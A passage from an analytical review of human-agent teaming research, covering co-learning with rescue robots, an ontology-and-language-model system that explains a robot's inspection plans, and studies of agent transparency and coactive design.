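People also used the book to take control and direct the agent, and the mutual adaptation that van Zoelen had observed in the other teams broke down. Another of the thesis's propositions is that humans like to control their machines as tools, and that a true partnership requires them to accept that the machine is better at some things. That may be so, but directing the robot isn't obviously a mistake in a task where the person is better at predicting which rocks will fall.

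The improvement is hard to interpret because the experiment compared using the whole Collaboration Book with not using it. The benefit could have come from the shared ontology or simply from having a convenient way to give a robot standing orders. A comparison with a plain menu of commands would help separate these explanations. The original design also allows either partner to recognise a pattern and propose it to the other, but van Zoelen leaves recognition by the machine to future work, so only people have proposed patterns so far.

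### Better understanding, same performance

Researchers from the same group also tested whether planned learning activities help a team (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch, 2021, *A study into Human AI Co-Learning*). In one activity, the human wrote a knowledge rule for a rescue robot, and the robot then explained how the rule would affect its future behaviour. This is close to revising a shared model. Participants who did the activities learned what the robot's knowledge lacked and how to add to it. They also described its behaviour more accurately, but their teams performed no better.

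In the journal article *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) describe this work as a Wizard-of-Oz evaluation, in which a person plays the part of the intelligent machine. They concluded that participants tended to treat the robot as a tool and did not realise that the learning activities would benefit the team.

In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) ran another study with an intelligent robot in a simulated earthquake area, where the team had to find victims and take them to a command post. Participants appreciated the robot more, interacted with it more and showed more commitment than those in the earlier study. As in the earlier study, participants who had learning activities gained more knowledge and understood the robot better than those who had none, but team performance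 did not improve.

Both experiments count against the assumption that people who understand an agent better will also get better results with it, though neither isolates the effect of an ontology. A team might need more practice before better understanding makes it faster, or the tasks might have offered too little opportunity for understanding to affect the results.

### One team's pattern as another team's play

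Recorded patterns could also help people who had no part in discovering them. In *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) collected 209 patterns from earlier studies with the rescue task and gave one to a robot before it met a new partner.

They used a neural network to group the patterns by structure and content, chose a simple group with a high success rate, and took the pattern nearest its centre. In this pattern, when a large rock lies on top of the pile, the robot picks it up and drops it at the side of the field, while the human does nothing. By Kim and colleagues' counts, at least 91 of the 209 patterns in the collection contain no human action. Like the students with their video clips, people in the rescue task often seem to have used the ontology to describe the robot alone.

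Twenty students then played eight rounds each with the prepared robot. The table compares a selection of their rounds with rounds in which the robot started without a pattern. Lower harm scores are better.

| Round | Success without pattern | Success with pattern | Victim harm without | Victim harm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 733 | 160 |
| 4 | 47.6% | 75% | 286 | 160 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 15% | 476 | 520 |
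| 7 | 23.8% | 5% | 310 | 880 |
| 8 | 25% | 10% | 535 | 1,190 |
| Average of all eight | 25.7% | 41.3% | 422 | 513 |

In the first round, 11 of the 20 new teams rescued the victim, whereas none of the comparison teams did. The round also showed that a robot can act on a pattern that a person wrote in the ontology's terms, at least in a simulation, which the video clips had left open. The size of the benefit is less certain because the comparison teams appear to come from an earlier study, in which case Kim and colleagues did not assign people to the two conditions at random. They also did not test a randomly chosen pattern or one picked by an expert, so the results don't show that their method of selecting patterns matters.

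By rounds 7 and 8 the prepared robot was doing worse than the unprepared one, and victims suffered more than twice as much harm. The later rounds introduce a brown rock that can make the rescue impossible if the team handles it badly. The stored pattern was about large rocks and did not cover brown ones, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it no longer matched the risks of moving debris.

For the new teams, this pattern was in effect a play. An earlier team had discovered it during a rescue, but the students received it ready-made, and it failed when the situation changed, as critics of plays would expect. The interface has a block for brown rocks, so a student could have recorded a different pattern for them. Van Zoelen and colleagues want a revisable model for this kind of repair, but Kim and colleagues do not report whether anyone attempted it.

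## The case for combining an ontology with a language model to explain a robot's actions

In the rescue experiments, people had to use the ontology's blocks themselves, and they often left out half of the teamwork. A robot could instead keep its own records in an ontology and have a language model put them into plain English, so that the person never sees a class or an axiom. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built for a robot arm that inspects computer parts alongside a person.

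The system produces knowledge-driven explanations, which a program assembles from the facts and rules in a knowledge base. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues expect this program and a language model to make up for each other's weaknesses. A language model alone has no record of what happened inside the robot and may produce a plausible but made-up explanation. A program that can only use the knowledge base won't add made-up facts, but its text is long and awkward. The system therefore retrieves the relevant facts and then has the language model rewrite them, a form of retrieval-augmented generation.

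They call an explanation "sound" if it follows logically from the robot's records, but those records can be wrong. With the frozen collar, a sound explanation would have included the false statement that the whole flock was on its way home.

They based the order of their work on Pat Langley's view that an agent must evaluate alternatives, store the evaluations, retrieve them and convey them to people to be able to explain itself. They took from Tim Miller's review of the social sciences the idea that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and want only some of the reasons. Their system therefore compares two runs of a task at a time.

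### Step 1: three numbers from each run

The task starts with a tray of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. The robot's arm photographs each case, and a trained model classifies it as damaged or correct. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the robot leaves the case for the person to review. One person and the robot completed 18 trays. The researchers varied the threshold and the order in which the person worked to make the runs differ.

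The program then calculates three properties of each run, which the researchers call a plan. The *makespan* is the time taken to inspect the whole tray. The *number of tasks* counts every inspection by the person or the robot, so it is at least 12 and rises when both of them inspect the same case. The *cost* is the number of times the robot was unsure. These are the values for the pair that the paper uses as its example:

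| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Makespan (time units) | 28.20 | 40.35 |
| Number of tasks | 12 | 18 |
| Cost | 0 | 3 |

The values for Plan Y don't quite fit the definitions, because 12 cases and three doubts should give 15 inspections, not 18. Perhaps the person checked three more cases without being asked, or the researchers made the numbers up for illustration. The knowledge base accepts both values because it has no rule connecting the two quantities. Such a rule would be easy to add, and catching this kind of mismatch is one of the better reasons to have a knowledge base.

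If the definitions do hold, the number of tasks is always 12 plus the cost, so two of the three properties carry the same information.

### Step 2: rules for "better" and "typical"

Lower is better for all three properties. If Plan X has a lower cost than Plan Y, a rule adds the fact that X is a *cheaper* plan than Y. Similar rules add that X is *faster* if its makespan is lower and *shorter* if it has fewer tasks. Another rule adds that X is a *better* plan only if it has the lower value for all three properties. In the example, 28.20 is less than 40.35, 12 is less than 18 and 0 is less than 3, so the rules derive all four facts.

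The rule for deciding which of two runs is "better" is strict. If they tie on cost and one is much faster, the robot draws no conclusion. It also draws none if one is faster and the other cheaper, which is when a person might most want advice. The researchers present the rule as an example that users can replace, for instance by weighting the properties differently.

The paper's example of stored facts lists Plan X as having a better cost value than Plan Y, but also as the more expensive plan. These rules would have prevented that error.

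The robot also classifies each property as typical or atypical. The researchers didn't want to set the limits by hand, so they calculate them from the runs, using the shortest interval that covers a chosen share of the data. Statisticians call this the empirical highest density interval. Suppose there are *n* runs and the share is α. The program sorts the values so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and calculates:

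- k = ⌈αn⌉, the number of runs the interval must hold, rounded up
- j = the value of i, from 1 to n − k + 1, that makes xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ − xᵢ smallest
- typical interval = [xⱼ, xⱼ₊ₖ₋₁]

For example, suppose five runs take 28, 29, 30, 36 and 50 seconds, and the share is 0.6, so the interval must hold three runs. The candidates are 28 to 30, 29 to 36 and 30 to 50, with widths of 2, 7 and 20 seconds. The program picks the narrowest, 28 to 30, so a run of 36 seconds is atypical.

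The researchers set α to 0.68 because about 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean. With 18 runs, αn is 12.24, so the interval must contain 13 runs and the program compares six candidate intervals.

A plan is typical only if all of its properties are typical. This rule would be hard to apply with OWL alone, because OWL allows for properties that haven't been recorded. The researchers wrote the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, which can check just the recorded properties. The rule classifies Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical.

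These labels are less informative than they sound. Each interval can leave out up to five of the 18 runs. If a different five fell outside each of the three intervals, 15 runs would be labelled atypical. Even if the intervals for cost and number of tasks always left out the same runs, ten of the 18 could be atypical. The method can also label runs atypical when a person would see no outliers. If all 18 runs took slightly different times within the same second, five would still be atypical. And the fastest run on record could get the same label as one that went badly.

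### Step 3: ACXON and the differences between two plans

The knowledge base now holds far more facts than a listener would want in an explanation. The system selects among them using ACXON, the Algorithm for Contrastive eXplanatory Ontology-based Narratives. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, who also wrote the rules for comparing plans, presented ACXON in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (2025).

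In one example, someone asks a robot for a drink. The robot can bring tea from the microwave, which takes six tasks and has a cost of 27, or cola from the fridge, which takes eight tasks and has a cost of 59. Both plans are valid, so the robot has to choose one and may have to justify its choice. An earlier ontology, OCRA, could represent one plan as better than another but didn't specify how a robot should decide.

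ACXON treats the knowledge base as a network of linked things and starts from the two plans. The level of detail determines how far it follows the links:

- **Level 1** covers relations between the plans themselves, such as tea being the cheaper plan.
- **Level 2** adds whatever each plan is linked to, such as its tasks and its cost, and how those things compare with each other.
- **Level 3** adds whatever those things are linked to, including the figures 27 and 59.

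The figures come so late because the ontology treats a plan's cost as a separate entity with a value. It does this because OWL can't express that 27 is better than 59, but can express that one cost has a better value than another. As a side effect, a listener has to ask for the most detailed account to learn even one number.

ACXON then removes facts that are true of both plans, such as the fact that each is a plan, and any facts that depend on those. Finally, it turns the remaining facts into text. It reverses some relations so that the plans are the subjects, groups facts that share a relation, puts direct comparisons first, and joins sentences with words such as "and" and "while".

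In the published narrative, the tea plan includes the tasks "T2-grasp object", "T3-got to waypoint" and "T5-give object", "while" the cola plan includes "T7-give object". In both T5 and T7, the robot hands over a drink. The narrative still contrasts them because ACXON removes a shared fact only when both plans link to the same entry in the knowledge base, and T5 and T7 are separate entries. Every statement in the narrative is true, but the word "while" could mislead a reader about how the plans differ.

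Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested ACXON on 30 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems, which involve rovers, crew scheduling, and a cellar lit by matches. They compared it with AXON, an earlier algorithm from *Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences* (Olivares-Alarcos, Andriella and colleagues). AXON narrates one thing at a time, so it had to run once for each plan.

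At level 3, ACXON used 91 facts on average, compared with 306 for AXON, and its narratives had an estimated listening time of a little over 4 minutes instead of 13. At level 1, ACXON's narratives took longer, at 9 seconds compared with 5, because AXON's shortest narratives only stated that both things were plans. AXON did better at level 3 on the Dale–Chall readability scale, where lower scores mean easier text, with 2.8 against ACXON's 7.9. The formula gives lower scores to text with shorter sentences, and AXON's narratives contain many short sentences.

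Nobody listened to these narratives. The researchers estimated how long they would take from word counts, assuming 160 words a minute. AXON had gone through a pilot study with users, but ACXON had not, and the researchers left a user study for future work. They acknowledged that four minutes is too long for a conversation and suggested giving the level 1 version unless someone asks for more. Another way to shorten the narratives is to restrict ACXON to one kind of thing. If it uses only the plans' properties and not their tasks, it retrieves seven facts in the drinks example instead of 15.

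### Step 4: the language model rewrites the narrative

For the drive inspections, ACXON's text is correct but nearly unreadable. The example narrative begins by stating that Plan X "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" Plan Y, and continues in that style for about 130 words. The system sends this text to a language model with instructions to shorten it, use easier language and keep the meaning. The researchers used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that runs on a single graphics card.

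The result is much better. It opens with "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y," then gives the three values for each plan and ends by calling X typical and Y atypical, in 47 words. The person can also ask for changes. When asked for a shorter version, the model cut the text to 33 words. It kept every number but dropped the fact that Plan Y is atypical, which a reader can't work out from the rest.

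Small losses like this one matter because no later step checks the rewrite against the facts. Through step 3, every statement comes from the knowledge base or follows from it by a rule. The language model then rewrites this text. The ontology can therefore guarantee that the narrative is sound, but it can't guarantee the same of the explanation the person reads.

The explanation also leaves out why the robot was unsure three times in Plan Y and never in Plan X, which an operator would probably ask. The researchers had varied the confidence threshold between runs, so a stricter setting could be the reason. But the threshold isn't among the three properties, so the system can describe how the runs differed but not why. In the drinks example, by contrast, if the robot chooses tea because the rules rank it higher, the facts in the narrative are its actual reasons.

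### Shorter and easier text

Eighteen runs make 153 pairs. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues generated a narrative for each pair at each level of detail and compared it with the language model's version.

| Level | Words, ACXON | Words, rewritten | Readability, ACXON | Readability, rewritten | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
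| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The reduction in length is useful. At 150 words a minute, a level 3 narrative takes about 12 minutes to hear, and the rewritten version takes less than one. The published example is unusually short, with a narrative less than a tenth as long as the average at that level.

Readability here is the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher is easier:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

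It improved a great deal at levels 2 and 3. There was no significant difference at level 1 because the original sentences were already short. All the other differences were statistically significant. The tests treat the 153 pairs as separate observations even though each run appears in 17 of them, but this hardly matters for gains in length as large as these.

The researchers also tested one kind of conversation, a request for a shorter explanation. At level 3, the request cut the average explanation from 121 words to 61, and similarity to the original narrative fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Readability stayed about the same.

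The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. One narrative of 4,876 words produced a 941-word explanation, mostly a bulleted list of almost every difference, with a readability score of −147. The paper calls this an outlier, which is fair, as the next worst explanation scored 56. It advises users to inspect the explanations and adjust the prompt, but an operator in the middle of a shift can't do that. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds by informal measurement, which is slow for a conversation. The paper predicts that lighter models will reduce the delay. It also acknowledges that a user study would give a fuller picture, and lists experiments on trust and collaboration as future work.

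### Testing the similarity score

The claim that the rewritten explanations keep their meaning depends mainly on the similarity column, where the researchers interpret averages above 0.7 as strong agreement. To calculate the score, they removed common words from both texts, counted how often each remaining word occurred and took the cosine of the two lists of counts:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

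Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times word *i* occurs in the two texts. The score is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the texts share no words.

The similarity measure ignores word order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same seven words, so their similarity is 1, although they can't both be true. Swapping X and Y throughout the full 47-word explanation makes every statement in it false, but doesn't change its length, its readability or its similarity to the original narrative.

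The researchers counted words with scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.CountVectorizer*, which by default ignores words of one character, including "X", "Y" and the costs 0 and 3. They don't name their list of common words. If they used scikit-learn's own, which appears in Debian's *stop_words.py*, they also removed "not", "no", "more" and "less", so "Plan X is more expensive" and "Plan X is less expensive" would be treated as identical.

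A true paraphrase can score 0 for similarity, as "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Y took longer" do with the default settings.

We can also score the published example, using the default settings and scikit-learn's own list. The 47-word explanation scores 0.79 against its narrative. Most of this comes from the word "plan", which occurs 26 times in the narrative. An explanation consisting only of "plan" would score 0.88.

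The published explanation is accurate, and the researchers read through the outputs looking for major surprises in format or content. But the similarity score doesn't show that the rewritten texts kept the original meaning. It would be easy to check this directly by counting how many claims each text keeps, drops or gets wrong, because the correct answers are already in the knowledge base. For example, the explanation of Plans X and Y makes 12 claims (four comparisons, six values and two labels). The 47-word version keeps all 12, and the 33-word version keeps 11.

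### Does an explanation need an ontology?

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also have a philosophical reason for including an ontology. A short version of their work, *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026), quotes the claim that "explanation presupposes semantics, and semantics presupposes ontology", citing *Explanation, semantics, and ontology* (2024) by the computer scientists Giancarlo Guizzardi and Nicola Guarino. Guizzardi and Guarino had already concluded in the paper's 2023 preprint, *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation*, that there is no explanation without semantics and no semantics without ontology. They took the first half of this claim from Browne and Swift, who were writing about neural networks.

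Semantics here means the connection between symbols and things in the world, at least as people conceive of it. An ontology is a theory of what kinds of things a description assumes exist and how they are related. For example, a passenger using the Amsterdam metro map to get from Sloterdijk to De Pijp should take line 50 and change to line 52 at Zuid, because those lines and stations exist and the two lines meet there. Anyone who doesn't know what a line or a station is can't follow that explanation.

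This is convincing, but it doesn't show that a robot needs an ontology *file*. The metro map has an ontology in Guizzardi and Guarino's sense, and passengers use the map without an OWL version of it. A plain log of the robot's inspections has an ontology too. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues add that a solid literature on ontology-based systems supports the premise empirically. Working systems can show that an ontology is one way to produce explanations, but not that explanations require one.

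Guizzardi and Guarino are wary of assuming that a formal model explains anything. They point out that OWL is only a logical language and doesn't commit anyone to a view of the world. They also analyse a small diagram of healthcare providers treating people, which is formally clear but doesn't specify whether several providers treat a person in the same treatment or in different ones. Even an improved version allowed one person to be both patient and provider in the same treatment, which its designer might not have intended. In a later talk, *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability*, Guizzardi described such models as "the beginning of the road to explanation, not the end".

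Guizzardi and Guarino look for *truthmakers*, the things in the world that make a statement true. Their method is a good test for the robot's explanation. The statement that Plan Y "costs 3" is true because the robot was unsure about a case three times, but an operator who reads it might think of money or energy. The narrative doesn't contain this definition, so the language model could not pass it on. *Knowledge Representation for Explainability* describes an earlier system, also for collaborative robots, that combined retrieved facts with plain-language definitions of the ontology's terms. Adding such definitions here could turn "costs 3" into the far more useful "the robot was unsure three times".

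### The missing comparison

The 2026 evaluation compares an ontology-based narrative with a language model's rewrite of it. Both versions depend on the ontology, so the evaluation measures only what the language model adds. Measuring the ontology's contribution would require a version produced by the language model without it. For Plans X and Y, the table of six numbers above contains almost everything in the final explanation, and a few lines of ordinary code could supply the labels "typical" and "atypical". A language model could presumably write the same 47 words from the table and those labels. Much of the improvement in length also comes from fixing a problem that the ontology-based narrative created.

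An ontology is easier to justify when the facts are more varied. ACXON isn't tied to cost or makespan, so it can narrate a new property, such as the robot's share of the work, without anyone writing a new template. When Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues added typical and atypical plans to the ontology, ACXON could retrieve these facts automatically. This saves little work with three properties, but it could save a lot with several robots and hundreds of kinds of fact that change over the years.

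Some evidence from finance suggests that deeper structure helps a language model. Peixoto, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses*, tested a chatbot with an ontology of the Brazilian financial system and business rules from an industry partner. They compared ways of choosing what information to give the model. Selection that used the ontology's deeper distinctions between kinds of thing, as well as the links in the graph, found more of the relevant entities, and the answers were more complete. They also cite OG-RAG, a system whose developers reported 55% better recall of accurate facts than with standard retrieval.

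Answering a customer's question can require many rules, so an ontology is more useful there than in comparing two trays. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues could run a similar experiment on their existing data. They would give the same language model each pair of runs twice, once as an ACXON narrative and once as a plain table, and count the false and missing claims in its output.

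## The case for transparency without a formal ontology

Almost everything in the inspection robot's explanation would have fitted in a table of six numbers. Many transparency researchers would be content with that table. They ask what a person needs to know about an agent, and when, and leave engineers to decide how to store the information. They have also tested their ideas on people. Whether advocates of ontologies can cite the results depends on what each experiment varied.

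### Status, reasoning and projection

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of an interface: how well it helps an operator to comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing environment. People perceive its elements, comprehend what these mean together, and project what will happen next. The model that Chen and colleagues proposed, known as SAT, specifies what an agent should display so that a person can do the same with the agent. An artificial sheepdog might display:

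- **Level 1 (status, goals and proposed actions):** Collecting stray A. Heading for (15, 15).
- **Level 2 (reasoning and constraints):** A is 42 metres from the centre of the flock. Taking a curved path to avoid scattering the others.
- **Level 3 (projections and their uncertainty):** A should rejoin the flock within a minute, but might bolt towards the creek.

In Endsley's theory, awareness accumulates from one level to the next, but Chen and colleagues don't require a display to build up information in the same way. An operator with seconds to decide might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

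Nor do they expect transparency to increase trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable agent should reduce it. They are more interested in the decisions people make:

| Agent's plan | Operator's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Accurate | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Inaccurate | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Inaccurate | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse |
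| Inaccurate | Overrides it but makes another mistake | Error |

A transparent interface should produce more of the two proper outcomes and fewer of the other three. This is a better test than asking people whether they trust the agent, because a display that leads people to accept everything will fail it. The farmer's reliance on the frozen collar counts as misuse.

Chen and colleagues predicted that more information would increase the operator's workload because there would be more to read. Designers can limit this by having the software calculate things like the chance of success, and by using graphics, such as icons whose size and opacity represent a vehicle's capabilities and its time to the target.

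The SAT model doesn't specify how the agent stores its information. A program could fill all three levels from an ontology, a database or a handful of variables.

### A planner that was wrong nine times in 24

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested how an agent's level of transparency affects its operator. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For every mission, the agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

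As transparency increased, participants in Mercado and colleagues' study performed better, trusted the agent more and rated the system as more usable. Their workload did not increase on subjective or objective measures, and they took no longer to respond. Earlier research had found similar benefits, but with the costs that Chen and colleagues predicted.

The rise in trust would be worrying by itself, given how often the agent was wrong. It is reassuring only because performance rose too.

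Mercado and colleagues varied how much the operators could see, but did not compare an ontology with any other way of organising the information. Advocates of ontologies can cite the experiment as evidence that seeing more of an agent's reasoning can help people decide when to follow it. However, the operators would presumably have done just as well if the same information had come from an ontology or from a spreadsheet.

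Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, report that the SAT model reduced both misuse and disuse in tests in three military settings, including Mercado's. Barnes and Chen helped to create the model as well as write the report, but they acknowledge that the decisions were static, so nothing a participant did in one trial affected the next. A farmer's task is different because the stray keeps running while the farmer reads the dog's display.

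### Mixed results in the reviews

Other research is less favourable. Adella Bhaskara, who reviewed the subject for Australia's defence science agency, found that more transparency improved some aspects of teamwork in some studies, but that the highest level did not always produce the best outcome. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two experiments with SAT displays in which trust rose with transparency, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. This is not a failure by the model's own standard, since an agent that reports uncertainty shouldn't necessarily gain trust.

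Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, whose doctoral thesis is *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), combined ten studies in a meta-analysis of task performance. The results did not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. They also do not show that transparency has no effect, because an average can be uncertain when some displays help and others do harm. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi reported that different ways of implementing transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts.

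Rajabiyazdi ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning system that advised them on maintaining equipment. It found no evidence that showing people the reasons for the system's output improved how they relied on the system. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but was less likely to miss a large one.

The evidence on workload is more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The 2017 experiments also suggested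 that transparency needn't increase workload. Chen and colleagues may have been too pessimistic, at least about carefully designed displays.

None of this research tested a formal ontology, but the proposal by Abbass and his collaborators to share one depends on people performing better when they receive good information about an agent. If that happens only with some displays and tasks, a well-made ontology could supply correct information and still not improve the team's performance.

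### Eight hundred drones on one screen

The designer of a swarm display also has to decide what to leave out. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for a person supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. The task resembles the way honeybees find a new home. Each group searches an urban area for possible targets within 500 metres, tries to agree on the best one, moves there, and then repeats the process. The operator helps the groups choose well and prevents two of them from moving to the same target.

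Roundtree and colleagues compared a display that showed every drone with an abstract one that represented each group as a whole. With the abstract display, the human-drone teams performed better, and operators with different abilities performed at about the same level. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the abstract display was more transparent, even though it hid 800 drone positions.

In a second paper, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) paired each display with each of two algorithms for the drones and found that no combination was best overall. The earlier work they review is consistent with this. Operators did worse with abstract displays than with individual ones when they had to guide a swarm to some places and keep it away from others. When a communication delay made a swarm hard to control, operators with a display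 that predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead performed as well as those with no delay.

These experiments didn't test an ontology either. They do support part of the case for one, because they show that the choice of concepts matters. Having an operator think about a group and its state instead of 200 drones is the kind of decision that ontology designers routinely make. But Roundtree and colleagues could compare the two choices without writing any axioms, by putting each on a screen and measuring what people did.

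### Teammates who depend on one another

Teammates have to act on what a display shows them about an agent. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers should ensure from the beginning that people can see what an agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it when they need to.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set four requirements for working together. The participants have to agree to cooperate, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

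An incident that Klein and colleagues observed at an Army exercise suggests that an ontology can't provide common ground, because people can share a record without knowing whether others have noticed what is in it. A critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure.

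They also give an example from aviation. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. If the automation then approaches its limits, the crew may take over too late or unprepared. An alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late. An ontology could contain a concept for an agent that is struggling but hasn't failed yet, but that wouldn't solve the harder problem of deciding when to tell the crew.

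Klein and colleagues credit explicit models of shared intentions with some limited success in coordinating software agents with each other. They observe that skilled human teams learn to predict one another through long experience, while bureaucracies with high turnover use written procedures instead. A written vocabulary might therefore help a farmer who works with a different dog every week more than one who has worked with the same dog for years.

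In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a design method. They call two parties interdependent when the parties rely on complementary relationships to manage what each lacks, or to take opportunities to work better together. For example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to find a safe path. This creates a second dependency, because the dog relies on the person to choose the destination.

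In their method, designers first split the task into parts and list the capacities each part requires. They then use colours to rate how well one team member could perform the part and how much another could help. For the performer, green means full capacity, yellow means imperfect reliability, orange means too little capacity, and red means no capacity. For the helper, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that the performer can't do the part without it, and red that the helper can't assist.

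Suppose we apply this to the artificial sheepdog. For catching a running sheep, the dog gets green and the farmer gets red. For knowing where every sheep is, the dog gets yellow, because collars sometimes fail. The farmer also gets yellow, because counting heads at the gate would make the result more reliable. So the designer should support that relationship, which requires three things:

- **Observability:** the farmer can see how many sheep the dog's software has counted into the flock.
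- **Predictability:** the farmer knows when the flock will reach the gate.
- **Directability:** the farmer can send the dog back if the two counts differ.

This would catch the sheep in the gully, and no ontology is necessary. It does take a designer who suspects the collars.

Johnson and colleagues explicitly avoid prescribing an internal model for the robot or the human. One of their diagrams pairs a robot that senses, plans and acts with a human who has beliefs, desires and intentions. The two can work together as long as the interface between them supports what they need from each other. Predictability might come from a complex formal model, or from something as simple as a part of the screen that people have learned to read.

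This is the most direct challenge to the idea of a *shared* ontology, because on this view the sharing happens in the interaction and not in the knowledge. Barnes and colleagues cite a similar argument from the psychologist Nancy Cooke, who thinks efficient teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on extensive shared knowledge.

Most of this case is theory and observation. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three disaster-response tasks. The contest compared whole systems, including software, interfaces and operators, so a team's score doesn't isolate the effect of its design method.

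*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports experiments in simulated environments showing that interdependence changes how an agent's transparency and explanations affect a team. The thesis also presents what Verhagen calls first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they carry out joint actions with the agent. If interdependence has these effects, some of the contradictions in the reviews may arise because participants in different experiments depended on the agent to different degrees.

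### Shared mental models with and without a file

Psychologists have good evidence that shared knowledge helps human teams. Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies in their 2010 meta-analysis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. They found that teams with stronger team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what, tended to perform better. The relationship remained after they accounted for the teams' behavior and motivation.

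Those studies examined knowledge in people's heads, and none compared formal ontologies with anything else. Advocates can cite the meta-analysis to argue that a shared understanding is worth having, but not that a shared formal ontology will produce one. Barnes and colleagues add that human teams are only a metaphor for human-agent teams. People decide using rules of thumb, emotion and imagery, while an agent might use if–then rules or probabilities.

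Felix Gervits and colleagues came closer to testing the advocates' idea in a 2020 experiment in which people worked with simulated robots. The teams performed better when the robots maintained a shared mental model. The robots' model was an explicit structure in software, so this result is more relevant than one about human crews. But the experiment compared having a shared model with not having one, so it did not test whether a formal ontology would do better than an ordinary database with the same contents.

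In the co-learning experiments with rescue robots, people came to understand the robot better but their teams did not perform any better, which is a reason to keep expectations modest.

### Asking the agent

The weakness of displays is that a designer has to guess what people will want to know. The SAT model gives the designer three headings, and coactive design adds a procedure for filling them in, but no designer will foresee every question a farmer might have. If the dog's software includes a language model, the farmer can ask, "Why have you stopped there?" or "What will you do if A runs for the creek?"

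Conversation could also do some of what an ontology is supposed to do. A farmhand who isn't sure what the dog's software means by "patrolling" can ask, and can object if the answer makes no sense for this paddock. The vet and the engineer can each get an answer in their own terms, without anyone first mapping one profession's vocabulary onto the other's. People settle most misunderstandings this way and rarely write down a definition first.

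This was not practical in 2019, when Barnes and colleagues judged that Siri and Alexa lacked the knowledge needed for collaboration in complex environments. They gave the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person would look for a table, but a program that takes the words too literally might drop the glass. One compromise was Controlled English, a form of language processing specialised for a particular domain, but Barnes and colleagues feared it would prove brittle when something new came up. Today's language models easily interpret the glass-of-water instruction correctly, which removes much of the reason for using Controlled English.

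Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, agree that language models have made agents easier to work with, but they don't think fluent conversation establishes a shared understanding. Their example is a personal assistant that organises someone's busy week. It may be allowed to reschedule a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps not to cancel an important meeting. The user and the assistant could talk easily for months before discovering that they disagree about which meetings are important.

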